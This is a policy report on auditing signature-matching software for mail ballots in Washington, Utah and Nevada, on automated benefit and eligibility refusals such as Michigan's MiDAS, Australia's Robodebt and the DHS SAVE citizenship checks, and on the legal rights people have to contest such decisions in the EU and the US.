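The 98.7% figure is of little use for judging rejections. Washington rejected only 0.72% of ballots that year, excluding late ones, so the auditors could have disagreed with every rejection and still agreed with more than 99% of decisions. Two people who each rejected 0.72% of envelopes at random would agree 98.6% of the time.

The audit offers some support for the rejections. It reports that the signatures either clearly matched or were obviously different in the vast majority of both accepted and rejected ballots. But it gives no separate agreement rate for rejected ballots, which is the number a wrongly rejected voter would care about. Carolyn Campbell's case in Ohio also showed that an obvious difference doesn't prove someone else signed.

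The disagreements are just as hard to interpret. If 1.3% of 3.6 million decisions were inappropriate, counties made about 47,000 inappropriate decisions. The whole state rejected fewer than 30,000 ballots, so counties must have accepted at least 17,000 signatures that the reviewers would have rejected. Most of these signatures were probably genuine, and the reviewers were probably stricter than the counties.

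Auditors and clerks can also make the same mistakes. In Washington, they had the same training and compared the same images, and the final reviewers came from the office that supervises county elections. The method did not include asking voters, so it could not have exposed a mistake that everyone shared.

The differences between counties are another reason for caution. If one county rejects seven times as many ballots as another with similar voters, and both decide appropriately, then "appropriate" covers a wide range of standards. The auditors observed that counties with low rejection rates were more willing to accept inconclusive signatures. Those counties also had a cure rate of 65%, compared with 50% elsewhere, but this explains only a factor of about 1.4 in rejection rates. The finding that a voter's chances depend on the county is stronger than the finding that the decisions were right,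 because it is based on recorded outcomes and doesn't require judging handwriting.

### Utah's checks on both errors

The Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General's *A Performance Audit of The Signature Verification Process* (2024) reports the two errors separately, unlike Washington's audit. A county clerk's office had already checked the petition signatures that three candidates collected to get on the ballot. The auditors re-examined a random sample of 1,000 signatures for each candidate.

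They judged that the clerk's office had wrongly accepted between 1.3% and 2.4% of the signatures it accepted, and wrongly rejected between 0.9% and 6.4% of those it rejected. The second range is much less certain because it rests on only three, two and seven mistakes. The candidate with the 6.4% rate had seven mistakes in a sample of only about 110 rejected signatures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 13%. A separate sample of rejected signatures would have avoided this problem.

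The auditors also telephoned 31 signers, and thirteen answered. Ten confirmed that they had signed, two did not remember and one denied it. At that response rate, an office would have to call nearly 480 people to get 200 answers. The calls were too few to estimate an error rate, but they were the only part of the audit that didn't depend on someone's judgment of a signature.

Utah Code's *Signature verification audits* (2023) requires each election office to audit 1% of signature comparisons before it separates mail ballots from their envelopes. Nobody may audit their own work, and the office must retrain or reassign staff as the results require. Because the audit comes before separation, the office can still act on a mistake. But the 1% is drawn from "the envelopes to be separated", which suggests that an office could comply without checking any rejected ballots.

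An audit also has to lead to action. *State election review finds high signature rejection rates* (McKellar, 2024) reports that state officials visited Utah County after its 2024 primary because of its high rejection rate. They found that about 25% of the signatures one employee had rejected should have been accepted. Managers acknowledged that the county's own audits had already identified several employees with high rejection rates, but the county had not acted on those findings. The county clerk, Aaron Davidson, replied, "Who defines 'too strict'?" He has a point, since the state's reviewers were also judging handwriting. But that doesn't explain why staff in the same office differed so much, which an office can investigate without settling whose standard is correct.

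### Nevada's daily audit

Nevada has the most detailed rules for auditing signature-matching software. State law requires a bipartisan team to review a random 1% of accepted signatures each day. If the team rejects even one, the Nevada Administrative Code says the county must immediately stop using the device, notify the Secretary of State in writing within 48 hours, and work with that office to fix the problem. Washoe County doubled its sample to 2% for the 2026 election.

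Suppose a device accepts 100,000 signatures over an election, so the team checks 1,000. If the team would reject 1 in 200 of the accepted signatures, the county is over 99% likely to stop using the device at some point. The chance is 63% if the team would reject 1 in 1,000, and about 10% if it would reject 1 in 10,000.

The rule therefore catches serious failures reliably, but it also makes a county that audits more signatures more likely to fail. With a 2% sample, the chance of failing rises from 63% to 86%, so Washoe's extra caution makes it more likely to lose its device. A team that knows one rejection will shut down the machine may also hesitate to reject anything. Mixing in signatures that staff had accepted by hand, without telling the team which were which, would reduce that pressure.

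A county could instead set a limit in advance. If it would tolerate disagreement on 1 in 1,000 accepted signatures, it could stop the device after four rejections in a sample of 1,000. This rule would stop a device performing exactly at the tolerated rate about 2% of the time, and a device with ten times that rate 99% of the time. It would respond more slowly to moderate problems, since a device with five times the tolerated rate would pass the audit about one time in four. Nevada's stricter rule is defensible for software that may only accept signatures, because stopping it mainly adds work for staff.

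The larger gap is that the daily audit covers only accepted signatures. Washoe County Registrar of Voters' *Automatic Signature Verification* confirms that the sample comes from signatures the software verified. A device could fail to match most genuine signatures and still pass the audit every day. The purchase test in the Washington Administrative Code has a similar gap, as do the state's approval rules.

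Nevada does cover human rejections to some extent. Clerks must periodically audit each employee who checks signatures, and retrain or remove anyone with an "irregular acceptance or rejection rate". This rule would have required a response in a case like Utah County's. It wouldn't help if the whole office were equally strict, because nobody's rate would look irregular.

### Results that should stop use

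An office should decide before the election which results will make it stop, because afterwards it will be under pressure to carry on.

| Audit result | Response |
|---|---|
| The software version, scanner or threshold differs from the one tested | Send every envelope to staff until a new test is complete |
| Wrong acceptances exceed the limit | Stop automatic acceptance and recheck accepted envelopes that are still sealed |
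| The software suddenly accepts far fewer known genuine signatures | Check the images and settings before continuing |
| Blind reviewers reverse one employee's rejections much more often than others' | Reassign the employee and re-examine all of that person's rejections |
| Blind reviewers reverse a large share of all rejections | Suspend rejections for mismatch and re-examine every one before certification |
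| The records are too incomplete to show what happened | Treat the audit as failed |

The last two matter most if software is allowed to reject cases by itself, because people can lose their votes every day it keeps running. Such a system should stay off until it has passed a test for false rejections.

### What to log and what to publish

In 2023, auditors in Clark County, Nevada, couldn't confirm that the county had checked at least 1% of the signatures its machine accepted, because the daily reports listed the number checked but not the total accepted. The Clark County Audit Department's *The Election Department Fully Resolved Most Findings* (2026) says the county has since fixed this. The daily reports now give both numbers, and the program always rounds the sample size up.

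A useful log would contain the following for each ballot:

- the score, threshold and software version, and which reference signatures the software used
- each reviewer's decision, with the reason, the time taken and whether the reviewer had seen the score
- the date and method of each notice, and any reply
- the final outcome and who decided it
- whether an auditor re-examined the case, and the result

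Recording the software version lets an office that discovers a fault find every ballot the faulty version handled. Nevada also requires counties to record who accessed a signature device for maintenance, when and why. The Washington Secretary of State's manual (2024) requires counties to document reviewers' decisions and allows extra reviews for quality control.

The public needs much less than this. An office should publish its threshold, software version, sample sizes and error counts, along with the numbers of flags, cures and rejections by reason and group. It should not publish signature images, which would give forgers something to copy. Small totals can also identify people or reveal how they voted. When a precinct has fewer than 10 mail ballots, Nevada combines their results with the precinct's other votes, and an office could merge small groups in its audit tables in the same way.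 Researchers who need the images could examine them at the office under a confidentiality agreement.

Washoe County already publishes its threshold, daily data files and a daily list of ballots that need a cure. Both major parties know where to find the list, and staff use the same one. But Nevada's rules require the signed report of each daily software audit to go to the county clerk's vault, and do not require the clerk to publish it. When a resident asked in November 2026 how the public could be sure the sorter was fair, the county answered that its safeguards were "not directly visible". Publishing the number of signatures audited and rejected each day would be a better answer, without revealing anything about any voter.

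### Face recognition as a model

Face recognition software gets the kind of public testing that signature software lacks. Developers submit their programs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs them on photographs the developers have never seen. NIST then publishes each program's false match and false non-match rates under the developer's name. A false match corresponds to a false acceptance, and a false non-match to a false rejection.

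These tests have exposed problems that average accuracy would have hidden. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), NIST's Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones, though the gap varied greatly between algorithms. A buyer could use the results to choose an algorithm with a smaller gap.

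The UCLA Voting Rights Project has proposed a similar programme for signatures. It would need new data, because counties don't have a reliable record of who signed each envelope, as there usually is of who appears in a government photograph. NIST would have to recruit people of different ages and backgrounds to sign on paper and on electronic pads, preferably years apart, and collect both casual and practised forgeries. It could then report both error rates at several thresholds and repeat the test for each new version of the software.

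NIST does not certify face recognition programs or decide what error rate is acceptable, and it could not do either for signature-matching programs without knowing how a county would use them. A national test couldn't reproduce one county's old licence images or hurried staff. A county could use the test to choose a product, but it would still have to audit its own decisions in every election.

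## Automated refusals of benefits and eligibility, and the right to contest them

An election office that flags a ballot can hold the sealed envelope and contact the voter, and it must decide by a fixed date. Agencies that pay benefits or keep voter rolls have sometimes lacked these safeguards when using software to refuse people. Official records on three such systems, two for benefits and one for voter eligibility, are detailed enough to trace how the errors arose and how hard they were to undo.

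### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process claims and detect fraud. The system compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without an employee reading the file. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

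Many of the discrepancies came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers report wages by the quarter, but benefits depend on what a person earns each week, and the agency often spread a quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 in every week, so she appears to have hidden $4,000, although everything she reported was true. In one group of cases, averaged wages featured in 72% of the findings that the agency later reversed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). A fault in importing data also often left the system without information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences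 93 Percent Error Rate*, which drew on records the Detroit Free Press had obtained.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had re-examined some of them and found 93% to be wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specified that this figure covers only findings the computer made by itself. Staff had some involvement in roughly 28,000 other cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But the high reversal rate suggests that this kind of human involvement was not an adequate safeguard.

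MiDAS also had no sensible threshold for finding fraud. Honest people with irregular hours often produce discrepancies, and fraud requires intent, which a wage record can't establish. MiDAS treated a discrepancy and an unanswered questionnaire as enough. Some claimants hadn't answered because the questionnaire had gone to an online account they no longer used.

Those who learned of the accusation had trouble answering it. An April 2016 audit found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Poor notice in 2014 had also kept people from appealing in time, and only 8% of the fraud findings that reached an appeal were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal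 are more likely than others to have a good case, so the 8% can't be applied to everyone accused, but the agency's own review also suggested that fraud findings were often wrong. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

The agency said it generally agreed with the auditors and was already making changes. It stopped issuing fraud findings automatically in August 2015. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages if it violated their due process rights under the state constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million in compensation.

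### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake by averaging income over a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services took people's annual earnings from the tax office, divided them by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with the income they had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the department could demand repayment.

Suppose a student receives a benefit for half the year while earning nothing, then works for the other half at A$2,000 a fortnight. The student earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, applying that average to the 13 fortnights on benefit produces an overpayment of A$425 in each and a total debt of A$5,525, even though the student owes nothing.

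A higher threshold would not have fixed the problem with robodebt's income averaging. Among people who reported honestly, the discrepancy was largest for those with the most uneven earnings, so ignoring small discrepancies would have reduced the number of letters while still targeting the people whose averages were most misleading. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, explains that the method assumed stable earnings all year. That assumption is especially poor for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

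Before Robodebt, staff often asked employers for pay records to prove a debt. Under the scheme, people had to find their own records, and the department was pursuing overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Some letters had no contact number and did not explain how the debt had arisen. The inquiry also heard that the benefits office refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

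The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each on average. It pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for a public inquiry.

Ministers and officials replied that governments had used averaging for years, and that the first letter only invited people to explain a discrepancy. Some people who received letters had been overpaid. But when someone did not explain the discrepancy, the department treated the average as proof, even though Australian law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Another department had warned in early 2015 that the plan might need new legislation. The inquiry found that the proposal later put to Cabinet was misleading, according to the Law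 Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. Scott Morrison, the minister at the time and later prime minister, rejected the inquiry's criticisms of him.

Individual appeals did little to stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, so no court had to rule on the method. The department kept using averaging against other people. It stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

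In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The commission also recommended referring several people for civil or criminal proceedings, as JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reported.

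### SAVE and the citizenship of voters

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a service that agencies have used since the 1980s to check whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. Election offices seldom used it, because they had to pay for each search, look up one person at a time and supply an immigration number they rarely had. In 2025 DHS removed the fee, allowed bulk searches and added Social Security records. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) reports that 101 election offices in 29 states had registered to use SAVE by October 2026.

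The new records were often out of date. Many immigrants receive a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the Social Security Administration does not always learn when they naturalise. If its file doesn't show that a voter is a citizen, SAVE searches other databases, but it can have trouble matching their records to the voter. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that some of the best citizenship records could be searched only with an immigration number. The errors therefore mainly affected naturalised citizens.

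Texas ran all of its more than 18 million registered voters through the SAVE system and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens", about 0.015% of the total. County officials had to ask those voters for proof of citizenship. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) explained that anyone who did not reply within 30 days lost their registration, but could get it back at once by supplying the proof later. Denton County temporarily cancelled the registration of one flagged voter, Anthony Nel, who had been a citizen for more than a decade.

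Non-replies leave the share of wrong flags in Denton County uncertain. Of the county's 84 flagged voters, 12 proved that they were citizens, and 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not, but staff had registered them by mistake. The other 58 cases remained unresolved, so the share of wrong flags could be anywhere from 14% to 83%. In Travis County, ProPublica and the Tribune found that 11 of 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the state's licensing agency. The Washington Times (2026) puts the number at 65, citing a county filing.

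Missouri went further. State officials told local clerks to temporarily block flagged voters from voting while the state verified the results. The list in St. Louis County later shrank by about 81%, from 691 people to 133. The city of St. Louis refused to suspend anyone, on its lawyer's advice. Asked about suspending voters before verifying the flags, Secretary of State Denny Hoskins conceded that it was a "good point".

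The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, published the first systematic study of the expanded SAVE system in December 2026. *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026) reports that SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked and that at least 22% of those flagged were citizens. That is about one in five flagged voters, although *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) describes it as misidentifying one in five American voters. If both percentages apply to the same population, checking a million voters would produce about 180 flags, at least 40 of them wrong.

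Even so few errors matter because very few voters are noncitizens. An audit in Utah found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones among more than 2 million voters, or about 26 per million. If SAVE wrongly flagged 40 citizens per million there too, about 60% of its flags would be wrong even if it caught every noncitizen. The 98% accuracy that DHS reports applies only to manual checks by the department's own staff. An advocate of stricter immigration rules told The Washington Times that this figure was good for a government programme.

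Each level of government defended its part by pointing to another. Brian Broderick, who oversees SAVE, said the system supplies information and states decide what to do with it. The Texas secretary of state's office said it had not checked the results before sending them to counties because it is not an investigative agency. Many counties did not know how to check the results, and several said they had not thought to ask the licensing agency, which had proof of citizenship for some of the people flagged. The process lacked a review by someone who had both the records and a duty to look at them.

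A wrong flag can threaten a person's registration and also expose them to a possible criminal investigation. DHS refers people whom SAVE identifies as noncitizens to its detectives, and by March 2026 it had passed on more than 20,000 names.

In June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the 2025 changes (*League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, 2026). She found that states were removing citizens based on inaccurate information (Swenson and Hussein, *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*, 2026). The department's general counsel accused the left of fighting to stop the government from solving problems "they insist do not exist". On September 25, the Supreme Court let the expanded system resume while the case continues. The three claims concern privacy and administrative procedure (U.S.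 Supreme Court, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026), so the case may end without deciding what a flagged voter is owed.

The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the only check of citizenship but is useful as a first screen. It can be used like signature software that may accept but not reject. SAVE can confirm that most voters are citizens, and a failure to confirm should start an inquiry. The Supreme Court describes the programme's rules in similar terms, since an agency must contact anyone whose citizenship SAVE can't confirm and ask for proof. But the voter must still provide that proof. An office could avoid sending many of these requests by searching state records first, as Potter County, Texas, did when it cleared three of its nine flagged voters.

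### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

A ballot cure is unusually simple because the only question is whether the voter signed the envelope. She knows the answer, and a new confirmation from her usually settles it. She doesn't need to find out which software the county used or why it gave her a low score. An accused claimant in Michigan or Australia had to reconstruct what she had earned in particular weeks, sometimes years earlier, and show why a calculation she had never seen was wrong. For a voter flagged by SAVE, the difficulty is somewhere in between. One document may settle the matter, but if she no longer has her naturalisation certificate, a replacement can take months to arrive.

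| What the person needs | Why it matters in a benefit or eligibility case | In a ballot cure |
|---|---|---|
| To know that software was used | The same fault may affect thousands of people | Seldom matters to the voter |
| The specific reason | She can't rebut "a discrepancy" without knowing which weeks and amounts differ | "Your signature did not match" is usually enough |
| The data relied on | The error may be in a record that another agency holds | Useful if the signature on file is old |
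| A reviewer able to change the result | An explanation does not restore a payment | Staff or the canvassing board can accept the ballot |
| No loss while the review runs | Rent and food can't wait for an appeal | The ballot stays sealed and can still count |

An agency should tell people when software was involved in a decision, because they otherwise mistake a fault that affects many claimants for their own bad luck. A claimant who learns that the agency averaged her wages can point out the flaw in that method, and a lawyer or journalist who sees the same sentence in a hundred letters can look for a systematic cause.

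The stated reason has to be specific enough to disprove. A voter who is told "Our records show that you may not be a citizen" has little she can check. If the notice instead says "Your Social Security record from 2009 lists you as a permanent resident", she can see at once that the record predates her naturalisation, and the reviewer can check one date instead of reopening the whole case.

The reviewer must have evidence beyond what the software used and the authority to change the result. A clerk who works from the same averaged income will calculate the same debt, and people tend to defer to a recommendation they see first. In Michigan, a reviewer would have needed weekly pay records. In Texas, county staff could clear voters once they had the licensing agency's files.

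Agencies resist pausing a decision because some of the people they accuse do owe money, and a pause gives those people time to spend or hide it. Suppose an agency accuses 1,000 people of owing $3,000 each, and half of the accusations are wrong. A six-month pause delays the recovery of $1.5 million, a little of which the agency may never get back. Without a pause, the agency also collects $1.5 million from 500 people who owe nothing and may have to borrow or miss rent to pay it. Collecting at once would be easier to justify if nearly all the accusations were right, but an agency can't know that until it has audited a sample.

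Pausing a removal from the voter rolls does little harm. The voter stays registered while the office checks, and if she casts a ballot in the meantime, the office can set it aside as provisional. Texas's promise of immediate reinstatement helps only people who learn of the cancellation before they need to vote.

### European law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, so people's protection against a public agency depends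 partly on how well the legislature drafted them.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have broadened these rights. The *SCHUFA* case (2023) began when a German lender refused a woman credit after receiving a low score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to. The same gap appears in the defence of SAVE, where the federal government supplies an answer and says that the states decide.

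In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

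Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency can try to escape it by having an employee approve each result. European regulators say that token approval doesn't count and that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, but people outside the agency can rarely tell whether the employee does. The right to contest a decision also doesn't suspend it.

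The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much and override them. Article 86 lets a person who receives a significant adverse decision obtain an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies even if an official made the final decision, so it covers some cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

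Neither article entitles the person to a new decision. Article 14 regulates how systems are designed, and Article 86 requires only an explanation. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt, which relied on division and subtraction, would probably fall outside it. Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind, including such software.

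Articles 14 and 86 were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to December 2, 2027 as the new date for uses such as benefits. The delay covers Article 14 directly. It does not name Article 86, but that article depends on the high-risk classification, which is also delayed.

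### US due process

The US has no general counterpart to Article 22. People refused by a public agency rely mainly on the constitutional right to due process, which judges apply through the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before stopping welfare payments, because a wrong decision could leave someone with nothing to live on. *Mathews* (1976) allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. Whether a person keeps a benefit during the review therefore depends on the programme.

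*K.W. v. Armstrong* applied these principles to a formula Idaho used to set how much Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, would spend on each adult with a developmental disability. Some people's budgets fell, and the notices did not explain why. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order barring the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice. In 2016 the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula itself violated due process because the state had built it on limited and flawed data and its results were too unreliable. Idaho agreed in a settlement to develop a new one.

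The 2016 ruling is valuable because it covers the method of setting budgets as well as the notice, so a clear letter about an arbitrary budget would not have been enough. In a Houston case the following year, a federal judge let teachers challenge the secret software that scored their performance because they had no way to check their scores, and the school district settled.

These cases help only people who have a protected interest, such as a benefit they already receive, and they don't apply to private companies. They are also slow; the Idaho dispute took about five years from the first lawsuit to the settlement. And a trial judge's ruling in one state doesn't bind courts in another.

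The National Voter Registration Act gives voters some additional protection by forbidding systematic removals of ineligible voters in the 90 days before a federal election. In *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State* (2014), the Eleventh Circuit applied the ban to a search for noncitizens that used an earlier version of SAVE. It reasoned that citizens removed so late might not have time to correct the mistake. But in October 2024 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to continue a similar programme days before the election, without giving reasons. The ban also doesn't help a voter who is removed earlier in the year, for example in March, and finds out in November.

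### State laws on automated decisions

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024, but the law never took effect. In May 2026 the state repealed and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data to make, guide or assist decisions about individuals in areas including jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits.

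A Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), describes Colorado's new AI law. An organisation must tell people before it uses automated decision-making technology in an important decision. If the result is unfavourable, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and to tell the person how to request meaningful human review. The person can also have incorrect data corrected. As written, the law provides four of the five things a person needs to contest a decision, but not a right to keep a benefit or a job during the review.

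Enforcement is the other weakness. People can't sue under the law themselves, so they depend on the state attorney general. Until 2030, an organisation that breaks the law gets 60 days to fix the violation, unless it was deliberate or repeated. A person refused a benefit could therefore be right that the law was broken and still have no way to get an order.

The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise is undefined and not binding. It asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. Businesses can fairly complain about having to plan for draft rules, but delaying human review would also leave people without a remedy in the law's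 first year. Consumer groups, including EPIC, want stronger rules. Mills (2026) reported in October, in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, that enforcement was suspended after xAI sued over the earlier law, so it is unclear when the first cases could begin.

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They are part of the state's consumer privacy law and apply only to businesses it covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A large lender or employer may have to comply, but a state unemployment agency does not. A Californian whom the state wrongly accused of benefit fraud would therefore still have to rely on the ordinary appeal process and the constitution.
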